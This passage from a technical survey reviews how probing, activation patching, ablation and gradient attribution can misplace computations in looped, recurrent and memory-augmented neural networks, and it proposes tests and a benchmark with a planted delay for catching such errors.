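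A stricter test used a donor with a different cycle. If the state after iteration $t$ holds only the current node, the model should continue from the donor's node along the receiver's links. Writing $\pi_d$ and $\pi_r$ for one hop on the donor's and receiver's cycles and $s$ for the shared starting node, a patch after iteration $t$ of a six-hop question should lead to

$$\pi_r^{\,6-t}\bigl(\pi_d^{\,t}(s)\bigr).$$

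The rate for this node exceeded the chance level of 6 per cent in only one of five runs, where it reached 19 per cent. The formula assumes exactly one hop per iteration, so a walk that ran one hop ahead or behind would count as a failure. The state may also carry information about the donor's links, not just a current node.

| Method, eight-iteration model | What it shows | How widely it holds |
|---|---|---|
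| Linear probe | Hops appear in order, about one per iteration | All three runs shown for eight hops |
| Early stop and output layer | Hop $t$ after iteration $t$, for hops 4 to 7 | One run |
| Patch, same cycle | Patched positions control the final node | Four runs, from iteration 2 or 6 |
| Patch, different cycle | Current node continues on new links | One run, weakly |

The probe and the lens agree on when the later hops happen in one run. The patches confirm that the state matters, but they don't confirm that timing. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may have found so little in Huginn partly because they trained no probes. Huginn's training also varied the number of iterations and sent gradients back through only the last eight, whereas each of these small models learned to spread its hops over a fixed number of iterations. The result makes it plausible that a looped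 model can compute step by step, but it doesn't show that Huginn does.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Two groups studied a recurrent network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three recurrent layers that run three times, or ticks, before every move. Its state persists between moves and has a position for each square of the board. Specifying a site in this network therefore requires a layer, a tick, a move and a square.

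In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these predictions form a plan for the level. Probes on the network's state did much better than probes on the raw board, and a probe on a single position did nearly as well as one on a three-by-three patch. Each square's part of the plan is therefore represented at that square's position, but it appears in all three layers.

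The researchers tested the plan on 200 levels where the player had a short and a long route, and on 200 where a box did. They added the probes' directions to the state to discourage the short route and start the long one. The table shows the percentage of levels the network then solved by the long route.

| Route changed | Directions added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
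| Player's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The probe's directions clearly have more effect than random ones, although the effects of random directions vary widely. The edit worked in every layer, so the experiment does not locate the plan in any one of them. The researchers also repeated part of the edit at every move, so the experiment cannot show at which tick the network commits to a route.

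In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder levels and edited single steps of the plan. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86 out of 100. Edits based on it changed the box's move as intended in 49 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent if any of the three other directions counted. The probe for the player's direction scored 72 but gave much less control, with success rates of only 7 and 21 per cent on the same two measures. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan, just as later iterations in Ouro restored the original answer.

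Both groups also gave the network extra "thinking steps", in which it saw the same board again but could not move. In Bush and colleagues' tests, five thinking steps added 15 ticks, and the decoded plan matched the player's later moves better over those ticks. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. Without them, the network failed some levels it could otherwise solve, and in those levels it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early.

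The network also gains time to plan by walking in circles. At the start of a cycle, its plan had an F1 score of 51, compared with 68 at comparable moments, but it then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60. Adding six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early cycles. A probe applied only at the network's first move could therefore read an unfinished plan, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not plan far ahead.

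In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels hold the plan, so it can be read without a probe. A channel for "right" is active on squares from which a box will later move right. From tick to tick, the network's convolutions extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Editing the channels for the player's path succeeded in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent using the earlier probe, which also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. For boxes, the success rate rose slightly, from 82.5 to 86 per cent.

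The highest editing score, 99.7 per cent, came from channels that hold only the next move and pass it to the output, so ranking sites by how well an edit works would put the plan in the wrong place. To find where the network stores the plan, the researchers erased what chosen channels had retained from earlier moves but let them recompute their values from a single observation. Erasing the 59 path channels this way lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

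## Memories that are written after they are read

At each token, a layer with a memory writes to the memory and reads from it. If it reads first, what it writes at a token cannot affect its output at that token. Mamba's one-position shift comes from trained filter weights, so another training run might not produce it. In the designs described here, the order of operations guarantees a delay, which in some of them can last for thousands of tokens.

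The predictions below about patches, gradients and probes are derived only from the published equations and algorithms, except where a named experiment also supports them.

### Two orders of operation

Suppose a layer adds $v_t k_t^{\top}$ to its memory at token $t$ and reads the memory with the query $q_t$. If it writes first,

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = M_t q_t,$$

and the output $o_t$ includes $v_t\,(k_t \cdot q_t)$, which comes from the token itself. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) calls this order read-after-write. If the layer reads first, $o_t = M_{t-1} q_t$, and $v_t$ cannot appear before $o_{t+1}$.

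Gated DeltaNet reads its memory both before and after each write, as *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. Before the write, it looks up the key to work out how much to correct. After the write, it looks up the query. Only the query lookup produces the output.

In the next table, a layer writes a fact with value 1 at token 3, and every query matches its key.

| Token | 2 | 3 | 4 |
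|---|---|---|---|
| Memory after the token, either order | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output if the layer writes first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output if the layer reads first | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A probe on the memory would give the same result for both layers. Patching the write at token 3 would distinguish them, because the patch changes the output at token 3 only if the layer writes before it reads. A probe on the residual stream at token 3 could find the fact in both layers, but this would not show that either layer had retrieved anything, because the residual connection carries the token past the memory.

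The delay matters most at the last token of a prompt, where researchers usually measure the logit difference. In a read-first layer, patching the write at that token has no effect on the next word, even if every later word depends on it. "The state at token $t$" could also mean either $M_{t-1}$, which the layer reads, or $M_t$, which it writes.

### Three procedures called chunking

Many recurrent models process text in chunks, but the word covers three procedures. Only committing writes at the end of a chunk delays them.

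Exact chunking is a faster way to compute a token-by-token rule. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) describes a write-first memory that computes the interactions within a chunk by matrix multiplication and passes the state from one chunk to the next. The result is equivalent to updating after every token, so with 64-token chunks a fact at token 10 can still affect the output at token 10.

Even when chunking is exact, patching can give misleading results, because the fast program may never compute the state after token 10. A researcher who could patch only the state after token 64 would see outputs change from token 65 onwards and might infer a delay that does not exist. Replacing the key and value at token 10 before the program processes the chunk avoids this mistake.

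Test-time training can use another kind of chunking. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), the memory is a small model whose weights take a gradient step at every token. To save time, the method computes the gradients for 16 tokens together, using the weights from the end of the previous batch. It still adds up the updates in order, so token 10 affects its own output.

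Computing updates from old weights changes how writes interact. Suppose the memory is linear and starts at zero, tokens 10 and 12 are in the same batch and share a key of length one, and each update is large enough to store its value in full. If the updates use current weights, the second write replaces the first, and the key then returns $v_{12}$. If they use old weights, each is computed without the other, and the key returns $v_{10} + v_{12}$. If the second write instead comes at token 20, in the next batch, it replaces the first. Whether patching token 10 affects later reads can therefore depend on whether a batch boundary falls between the two writes.

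In the third procedure, the model keeps its memory fixed throughout a chunk and applies the writes at the end. *SchemaMem* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) uses this design. With 64-token chunks, a fact at token 10 is first readable from memory at token 65. A fact at token 64 is also readable at token 65, but adding one token at the start of the prompt moves the fact to token 65, and it is then not readable from memory until token 129.

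| Procedure, with 64-token chunks | First output that a write at token 10 can affect | Do later writes in the chunk take account of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact parallel computation | Token 10 | Yes, under a delta rule |
| Gradients at old weights | Token 10 | No |
| Commit at the end of the chunk | Token 65 | No |

Goo and colleagues' models commit every 96 inputs and whenever the task switches between writing and querying, so every write is committed before the next query. When the researchers set the state to zero after each commit, accuracy on written values fell below 1 per cent in all 27 models. This confirms that the state carries those values between chunks, but it does not show where in the state they are held, because the test erased every layer's state together.

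### Attention covers the wait

Language models need recent text that has not yet been written to memory, so designs with long chunks add attention over a limited window. The language models in *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) read from memory before writing each chunk of 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) updates its model's weights about every 1,000 tokens and uses an attention window of about 8,000 tokens.

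With those settings, only attention can supply a fact that appears at token 10 until the first memory update. For roughly the next 7,000 tokens, both attention and the updated weights can supply it. Removing the update then might leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the memory had not stored the fact. It would be fairer to test after the fact has left the attention window, and later still if several attention layers can relay it.

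In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026), the memory takes its key from position $t$ and its value from the hidden state at $t+1$, so changing the value stored for $t$ requires patching position $t+1$. During training, the memory also drops the pair that crosses each chunk boundary. With 64-token chunks, for example, it would not store the link from token 64 to token 65.

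At inference, the trained model reads the whole prompt with its original weights. The memory takes effect only when generation starts, so it does not affect any prompt position. If the first answer token comes from the pass that reads the prompt, as it usually does, the memory cannot affect that token either. The standard test of a one-token answer would then miss the memory.

### A robot policy that writes after acting

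*MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. At call $t$, the model reads $M_{t-1}$ and produces up to 50 steps of movement. After the robot carries them out, the model stores the encoding of a new camera image with a summary of the actions to form $M_t$. The model has to read before it writes because the stored value includes the result of the actions.

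The model makes this write at the start of call $t+1$, so a tool that labels activations by call would assign the write to the wrong call. The new image also affects the next action both directly, as the current view, and through the memory. Patching the image changes both routes, while patching only the stored value isolates the memory's effect.

In one task, the robot has to carry a block from one of four pads to the centre, press a button and then return the block to its original pad. It chose the wrong pad in 37 of 50 trials without memory and in 13 with memory. The full design also keeps a compact copy of the first image, but that accounts for little of the gain. The task's success rate was 6 per cent without memory, 34 per cent with the delayed memory alone and 40 per cent with both.

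Those results do not show which write preserved the starting pad's position. According to the equations, the first image is never stored as an image, because the first write uses the second image. The delayed memory must therefore get the pad's position from a later image, the actions, or the key and gates for the write.

On another benchmark, the model plans again every five steps but rotates through ten copies of its memory, so each copy still updates every 50 steps. Events at call $t$ therefore first affect an action through memory at call $t+10$, and a patching test that checked only the next call would show no such effect. The stored summary also covers all 50 predicted actions, although the robot carried out only five before planning again. A probe of the memory could therefore decode movements that never took place.

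### Writing during or between thinking iterations

In *Memoir*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) tested whether a model should write to memory while it refines an answer over several iterations. In each iteration, one version of their small model reads the memory, updates its working vector and then writes to the memory. The other version writes only between forward passes, so the memory stays unchanged during the iterations.

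After 240 training steps, recall averaged 0.520 for the version that wrote in every iteration and 0.656 for the read-only version. After 960 steps, both scored 1.000. Rewriting therefore slowed learning, but may not have limited what the model could eventually do. Jaber and Jaber note that the version that wrote in every iteration made about seven times as many writes, so they cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of the number of writes.

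Probe results also have to be interpreted differently in the two versions. In the read-only version, the memory is the same at every iteration, so any change in what the probe decodes must come from the working vector. In the other version, the change could come from the working vector or the memory.

### An answer position that reads unwritten rows

*Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) writes into a table that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next already contains. At each position, the last two or three tokens select 16 rows of the table, and the model feeds them into the residual stream before attention in layer 2. The method leaves the original table unchanged and stores changes on top of it. During training, the model predicts each 512-token block from the existing memory, and the method then stores that block.

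Wu wrote ten long dialogues into the model's memory and then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. The model answered every question with "No information available", whether its memory held the right dialogue, a different one or nothing. With the full dialogue in its context, it scored 56.8 out of 100.

A delayed write cannot explain this failure, because Wu stored each whole dialogue before asking any questions. The first answer token comes right after the chat template's fixed text, and the 16 rows the model reads there had never been written. Those rows were identical in all the memories, so swapping them could not have changed anything.

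Wu considers this explanation plausible but not established, since attention could still have brought information from rows read earlier in the question. The writer had also been trained only to continue text, where it helps to store information under words that will recur, and it never had to make a fact available from a different position.

A second experiment in the paper is closer to a localisation test. After the model had stored 35,000 language exercises, its layer-2 activations on unrelated maths prompts had changed by 188 per cent. Wu traced the change to eight rows for a colon followed by a new line, a sequence that occurred in every exercise and at the end of every maths prompt. Resetting those rows cut the change to 2.9 per cent and removed almost all of the improvement in maths answers that the stored exercises had produced.

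For Wu's simpler writer, resetting rows at the end has the same effect on later reads as never having written them. A second writer reads the current memory while processing new text, so an early write can influence later writes to other rows, and resetting the early row at the end does not remove that influence.

### Neighbouring blocks with no connection

Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Ladder-Residual*, introduce a delay between layers instead of tokens. When a model runs on several GPUs, each attention or MLP block normally waits for the GPUs to combine the previous block's output. Ladder-Residual starts the next block without it. If $x_i$ is the residual stream after block $i$, and $h_i$ is that block's computation, then

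$$x_i = x_{i-1} + h_i(x_{i-2}).$$

A standard transformer would use $h_i(x_{i-1})$. Here each MLP does not receive the output of the attention block just before it, and the next attention block does not receive that MLP's output. Block $i+2$ is the first that can read the output of block $i$, so path patching from block $i$ to block $i+1$ must have exactly zero effect on every prompt.

Patching the whole residual stream also becomes harder. In a standard transformer, replacing $x_i$ at every position determines everything computed afterwards. In Ladder-Residual, block $i+1$ still reads $x_{i-1}$, so a researcher has to replace both $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$. The published algorithm passes each layer's two newest outputs separately from the residual stream, so a logit lens applied to the stream variable that a layer returns would miss that layer's own contribution.

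Zhang, Mishra and colleagues converted the upper half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to this design. Its score on school maths problems fell from 85.0 to 10.5 per cent, then rose to 86.8 per cent after further training. The original model evidently depended on the missing connections, but retraining restored the score without them. A circuit in the original that uses one of these connections cannot be present unchanged in the converted model, even though the two models perform almost equally well.

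### When a zero gradient is misleading

Training code often stops gradients at certain points to save memory. If it stops them after every step, a write in a write-first layer can still receive a gradient through the output at the same token, but a write in a read-first layer receives none, because the first output that depends on it comes after the stopping point. Pala and colleagues therefore train on sequences of calls, so that training can adjust earlier writes based on errors in later actions.

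The table shows what each tool would report if a researcher cut gradients at the end of a call, iteration or block.

| Design | First effect of a patch | Gradient with the cut | Same-step probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemBodied, one memory | A write from call $t$ affects the action at $t+1$ | Zero for every write | What call $t$ reads from memory excludes its own result |
| Memoir, writing in each iteration | A write in one iteration affects the next | Zero for every write | What an iteration reads excludes its own write |
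| Memoir, read-only | A write affects the next forward pass | Zero for every write | The memory stays the same throughout the pass |
| Delta N-gram | A write affects a later block that reads the same row | Zero for every write | What a block reads excludes its own writes |
| Ladder-Residual | The output of block $i$ affects block $i+2$ | Zero from block $i$ to $i+1$, with or without a cut | The input to block $i+1$ excludes the output of block $i$ |

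The zero is correct in Ladder-Residual because the connection does not exist, but in the memory designs it results from the cut, and patching the stored value could still change a later output.

Gradient attribution can miss some of what influences a memory, even in a model trained on long sequences. In MemBodied, gradients stop where the image enters the stored value, so attribution along that route gives the image no credit even though its content shapes the memory. Some credit can still reach the image through the keys, gates and actions, which would make its score too low or distorted rather than obviously zero. Wu's second writer similarly stops the gradient at the encoded text, which hides the influence of old memory on new writes without removing it.

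## Tests that catch a wrong location

Seven tests can show that a localisation claim names the wrong site. This section lists them roughly in order of how much compute they need, and the least demanding take only a few extra runs of the model. Each test needs a claim that names a full site, meaning the layer, the activation inside the component, the token position and, in a looped model, the iteration.

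### Patches with a known result

Researchers patch a model through hooks, which are functions that run when the model reaches a given point and can read or overwrite the activation there. A misplaced hook still returns ordinary-looking numbers, so the first test is a patch whose effect we can predict from the model's design. The effects below use the usual scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (full restoration).

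| Patch | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| An activation replaced with itself | 0 |
| Any activation before the first token that differs between the prompts | 0 |
| The residual stream at every position after one layer | 1 |
| Every recurrent state, convolution buffer and attention cache after token $t$, when all later tokens are the same | 1 |

These values should be exact apart from rounding. If the last patch gives a value below 1, it left out part of the memory, perhaps the convolution buffer. The third rule fails for two designs. Huginn receives the prompt again at every iteration, so replacing its state leaves the old prompt in place. In Ladder-Residual, two successive residual streams have to change together.

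*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) describes a hook fault in the transformer StableLM-2 1.6B. Marín ran the same question with a right answer added and then with a wrong one, and copied one layer's input from the first run into the second. Recovery was about 1.0 at every layer, including the first, and averaged 1.38 on one group of questions.

Marín traced this to the code that matched recorded activations to layers. The code worked for models that keep their layers under one name, but StableLM uses another, so the patch inserted a nearly final activation at every layer. The corrected code records and overwrites through the same hook, so both always happen at the same place in the model. Marín also warns that requesting all hidden states while patching can make two sets of hooks call each other, which may produce invalid numbers without warning.

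Marín excluded StableLM on the grounds that a patch at the first layer cannot restore the answer and that recovery cannot exceed 1, but neither rule holds in general. In this design, a valid patch should give a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer, because the two runs share every token before the answer and the patch replaces the only position that differs.

By that standard, 1.38 is still wrong, and so are the results that Marín kept. LLaMA-2 13B averaged about 0 and Mistral 7B about 0.2, with standard deviations close to 1, possibly because the sample answers are whole sentences and the method requires single tokens. Marín's conclusion that no single layer restores the right answer is therefore unreliable until someone repeats the experiment with patches that pass this test.

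Patches whose correct result is known in advance catch wrong indices, hooks that never run and recordings that keep only the last iteration, but they do not catch a working hook whose name suggests a different site.

### Hooks for hybrid models

TransformerLens is an open-source library for recording and editing activations. Its third version wraps the original model code instead of rewriting each architecture, which removes one source of discrepancies. In June 2026, its benchmark suite did not cover state-space models because it assumed transformer-shaped layers. By September, according to the README, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, the suite covered Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Nemotron-H, the Granite hybrids and the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5. The suite checks that the wrapped model matches the original, that the hooks work and that the model generates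 sensible text.

A model can pass all of these checks and still have hooks that are easy to misread. The documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_delta_net module* lists a hook called `hook_q`. This hook reads the query right after its projection in a softmax-attention layer, but after the short convolution in a Gated DeltaNet layer. A researcher who patches `hook_q` at one position in every layer of Qwen3.5 therefore edits some queries before the layer has mixed in neighbouring tokens and others afterwards. In the Gated DeltaNet layers, `hook_q_pre_conv` is the hook that matches `hook_q` in the softmax-attention layers.

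While the model generates text token by token, only the hooks on the layer's input and output run. A patch on a key or a gate then does nothing, which could be mistaken for evidence that the site has no effect. In Mamba-2, the convolution's hook also doesn't run during generation, according to *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.ssm2_mixer module*. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving the model the prompt and answer together in one pass. Neither page lists a hook for the recurrent state, so a state transplant has to use the model's own cache or another tool.

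TransformerLens can also compute an attention-like matrix for a Gated DeltaNet layer, but the formula in the documentation leaves out the step that erases old content. Suppose two tokens write at full strength under the same key, with no decay. The layer's memory returns only the later value, but the matrix gives both tokens a weight of 1. The matrix's columns also refer to positions after the convolution, so it can have the same position error as Mamba's attribution maps.

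### Neighbouring sites and separate routes

A sweep repeats the intervention at positions, layers and iterations around the claimed site. The convolution's window sets the range of positions, so with a window of four tokens, the sweep should include the claimed position and the next three. Testing these positions at the claimed layer and one layer on either side, over four iterations, takes 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 patched runs for each prompt pair. In a looped model, each patch has to apply to a single iteration.

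The sweep has to run inside the layer to catch a shift caused by the convolution. If the model updates a memory at the end of each chunk, the experimenter also has to move the fact across a chunk boundary and measure outputs after the next update. A sweep changes one site at a time, so it can still miss a computation that several sites share.

Patching the convolution, state, gate and output separately shows how information moves through a layer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso took this approach by patching individual convolution slices. It is just as important to separate a token's content from its gate, because the two can have opposing effects.

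For example, a simple gated memory, $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, might hold a value of 1. The next token has content $x_t = 0$ and gate $g_t = 0.1$ in the receiver's run, and content $x_t = 0.5$ and gate $g_t = 0.9$ in the donor's run.

| Patched from the donor | New state | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | – |
| Content only | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Gate only | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Both | 0.55 | −0.35 |

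Patching the whole token gives −0.35, but the gate alone has a much larger effect. Changing the gate and content separately gives effects that add up to −0.75, so the remaining +0.40 comes from changing them together. In a real Mamba layer, the gate depends on the SSM input, so the experimenter has to hold the gate at the receiver's value while changing the content. Route patches can find a token that clears the memory without adding to it, which a map with fixed coefficients misses. They cannot show whether another layer could perform the same function.

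### Removal, transplants and groups of layers

Removal and transplant answer different questions, so they are most useful as a pair.

| | Transplant gives the donor's answer | Transplant does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal lowers accuracy** | The site can determine the answer, and the model cannot fully replace it | The model needs the site, but its output alone does not determine the answer |
| **Removal changes little** | The site can determine the answer, and other layers can replace it | No evidence for this site alone |

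The first recurrent block in Qwen3.5-9B belongs in the top right cell and the Address block in the bottom left. A transplant can fail because a later layer overrides its effect. Recording the attention of the first layer that reads the information, as well as the final answer, shows whether the transplant had an effect before that point.

If single layers show nothing, the next step is to repeat both interventions on blocks of layers, starting with consecutive ones, because a 32-layer model has 528 runs of consecutive layers but more than four billion possible sets. Testing consecutive layers would find the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B, but not the five separate blocks that share the computation in the 27-billion-parameter version.

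When a probe has selected the units, the difference-set test that Jiang and Zhang used on Mamba-2 can show whether a second selection rule finds important units that the probe missed. The test requires at least five ablations, each with its own random controls, and it cannot find units that both rules miss.

### Random changes of the same size

An ablation removes what a component computed, but it also pushes the residual stream away from its usual values. At some sites, any push of that size may do harm. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated these effects in a family of hybrid image classifiers. In each hybrid stage, all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks, so an apparent difference between the block types could be due to depth.

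The researchers ablated a block by replacing its output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$, which adds $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. As a control, they added the same $\Delta$ with its channels shuffled. A change of (3, 0, −1) might become (0, −1, 3), which has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed. The content effect is the accuracy after the shuffled change minus the accuracy after the ablation. A positive value means that losing the block's own output lowers accuracy more than a shuffled change of the same length does.

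In MambaVision-T, changes of a given relative size did several times as much damage in attention blocks as in Mamba blocks, but shuffled changes did nearly the same damage in the same places. Without the shuffled comparison, ablation would suggest that attention blocks matter more. Over 50,000 images, the model's average content effect was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. The same test did find content effects in two classifiers that use only attention, with the largest reaching 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T.

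Part of this contrast arises because intervening on a single block in MambaVision does little damage, 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 in the two attention-only models. Relative to that damage, the content effect in MambaVision was similar to Swin-T's but far below DeiT-Small's. The result therefore does not show that MambaVision's blocks compute nothing useful.

Larger effects remained after matching when Kousar and Zia removed blocks together. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals, and did far more damage than shuffled changes to the same blocks. They also replaced the input-dependent step size, $B$ and $C$ with averages. Doing this in one block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points. Across all Mamba blocks together, dependence on the image accounted for 20 to 32 per cent of the blocks' contribution,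 mainly through $B$ and $C$.

One random control is not enough for effects this small. In MambaVision-T, the damage from shuffling the same block's change varied between shuffles, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points, so Kousar and Zia averaged the results of ten shuffles. Testing one block with the real ablation and six controls took 14 minutes, while an ordinary evaluation of the model took 2.

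Shuffling needs care in hybrid language models because a few entries of the residual stream are enormous, and it could move a huge change into a channel that normally holds small values. Flipping the signs of random channels avoids this, but it is a weaker control because about half of the channels stay as they were in the real ablation. For a transplant, another useful control is a donor prompt that is worded differently from the receiver prompt but has the same answer. This transplant should leave the receiver's answer unchanged.

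### Models with a known mechanism

Nobody knows the full mechanism of an ordinary model, so the results of these tests can't be checked against it. Ground-truth benchmarks use models built to have a known mechanism. Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the location of each step is known. InterpBench trains small transformers to carry out a known computation in chosen components, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's are.

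A benchmark can give the wrong answer a good score even when the mechanism is known. Automated tools search for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Researchers usually score a circuit by faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's output when they replace everything outside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this score on ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained language models. They swapped components in and out of known circuits to make pairs of equal-sized circuits, then checked which circuit in each pair gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts.

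In the InterpBench models, the worse circuit received the higher faithfulness score in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs of altered circuits when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 8.4 to 70.2 per cent when the replacements were zeros. Geng and colleagues argue that the replacements change the inputs to the circuit's own components, so a circuit can score well because it is robust to those changes. Restoring selected signals from the full model reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings that they had selected for this test.

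The measure of the better circuit also depends on replacing everything outside it, so it reflects behaviour and does not directly count correct components. A localisation benchmark should instead score the sites a tool identifies.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) provides ground truth about the process that generated the data, but not about where the model does its computation. X trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, grouped the models' activations into four clusters and estimated how often one cluster followed another. The table shows how far these estimates were from the true transition probabilities, so lower values are better. The rows differ in how clearly the visible symbols reveal the hidden state.

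| Visibility of the state | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy case, the trained model looks much better than the shuffled control, but an untrained transformer does almost as well. Only the medium case shows a clear benefit from training. Probes of recurrent models also need an untrained control, because even a random recurrent layer can retain traces of recent tokens.

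X also intervened on the model in the easy case, replacing an activation with its average for a chosen state. The gap between the model's output and the output expected for that state fell from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. This shows that the activation affects the prediction in the expected way, but not that the model computes the state at that site.

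Tracr, InterpBench and Markovian Circuit Tracing all use transformers, so a tool could score perfectly on their models and still report the wrong location for a write that a short convolution delays.

### A benchmark with a planted delay

A benchmark for this error needs models that behave identically but store a token at different positions. One recurrent layer with hand-set weights is enough:

$$x_t = u_{t-d}, \qquad h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad y_t = g_t h_t.$$

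The layer input $u_t$ is a name's vector at position $s$ and zero elsewhere. The convolution delays it by $d$ positions, where $d$ is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the model. The output gate $g_t$ is 1 at the last token and 0 before it. If the name appears at least two positions before the last token, all three models add the same vectors to the residual stream at every position. They differ only in where the name reaches the SSM input, which is position $s + d$.

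The tool has to locate the name in the SSM input without being told $d$. It returns weights $w_j$ over positions $j$ that are not negative and add up to 1. If $m_j$ is the true share at each position, two numbers score the result:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_j \min(w_j, m_j), \qquad \text{offset} = \sum_j j\,(w_j - m_j).$$

With a delay of one position, four possible results would score as follows.

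| Tool's result | Overlap | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on $s$ | 0 | −1 |
| All weight on $s+1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Equal weight on $s$ to $s+3$ | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| Half on $s$ and half on $s+2$ | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why the offset cannot replace the overlap. If the three delays are equally common, a tool that always reports the same offset from $s$ has an average overlap of one third, so a useful tool must score higher. A filter that splits the name equally between two positions would test whether the tool can recover both shares.

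The benchmark should also contain a decoy layer that stores the name at $s$ but keeps its output gate closed. A probe would find the name there, but patching the layer could not change the answer, so any weight a method assigns to the decoy counts as an error. For hybrids, three delayed layers could each supply part of an attention layer's query, with the parts set so that only transplanting all three redirects the answer.

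Hand-set layers are easier to analyse than trained ones. A harder version of the test would fix only the convolution and train the other weights on text. Its builders would then have to patch every position inside the layer to confirm that training had not created another route.

### Patches along learned directions

Researchers often patch a single direction within an activation, because a concept may occupy only part of it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway.

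Suppose an activation has two entries. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is 0 in both prompts. The donor's activation is (1, 0) and the receiver's is (−1, 0). Copying the donor's whole activation into the receiver doesn't change the output, since the second entry stays at 0. Copying only the component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ turns the receiver's activation into (0, 1), which changes the output because the second entry now has a value that neither prompt produced.

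Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to indirect object identification. They also connect it to fact editing, where a small change to a weight matrix can activate a dormant pathway whether or not the model stores the fact there. This may be one reason edits in Mamba-2.8b succeeded in three different matrices, though nobody has tested that explanation in that model.

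Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that seem intuitive and desirable. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The disagreement is partly about what counts as part of a mechanism, since the same pattern can be described as two active parts that cancel. Under either description, the patched direction alone misrepresents what the whole activation does.

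Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a test. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, patching the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the second entry by +1 and patching the perpendicular direction changes it by −1, so patching the whole changes it by 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

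Training can select such parts. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching it produces the donor's answer, usually with a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. At most sites inside the models that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, patching a learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, including at some sites where the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, training the direction to match the effect the network itself produces.

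Anyone making a claim based on a learned direction should also report the result of patching the whole activation at the same site. In the planted-delay model with $d = 1$, the SSM input at the name's own position is identical in both runs, so patching any direction there has no effect. If the filter mixes tokens, the two runs differ at that position, and training could find a direction that uses this difference. The whole-activation patch is also limited, because other positions may still carry the receiver's information.

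### Which test exposes which displacement

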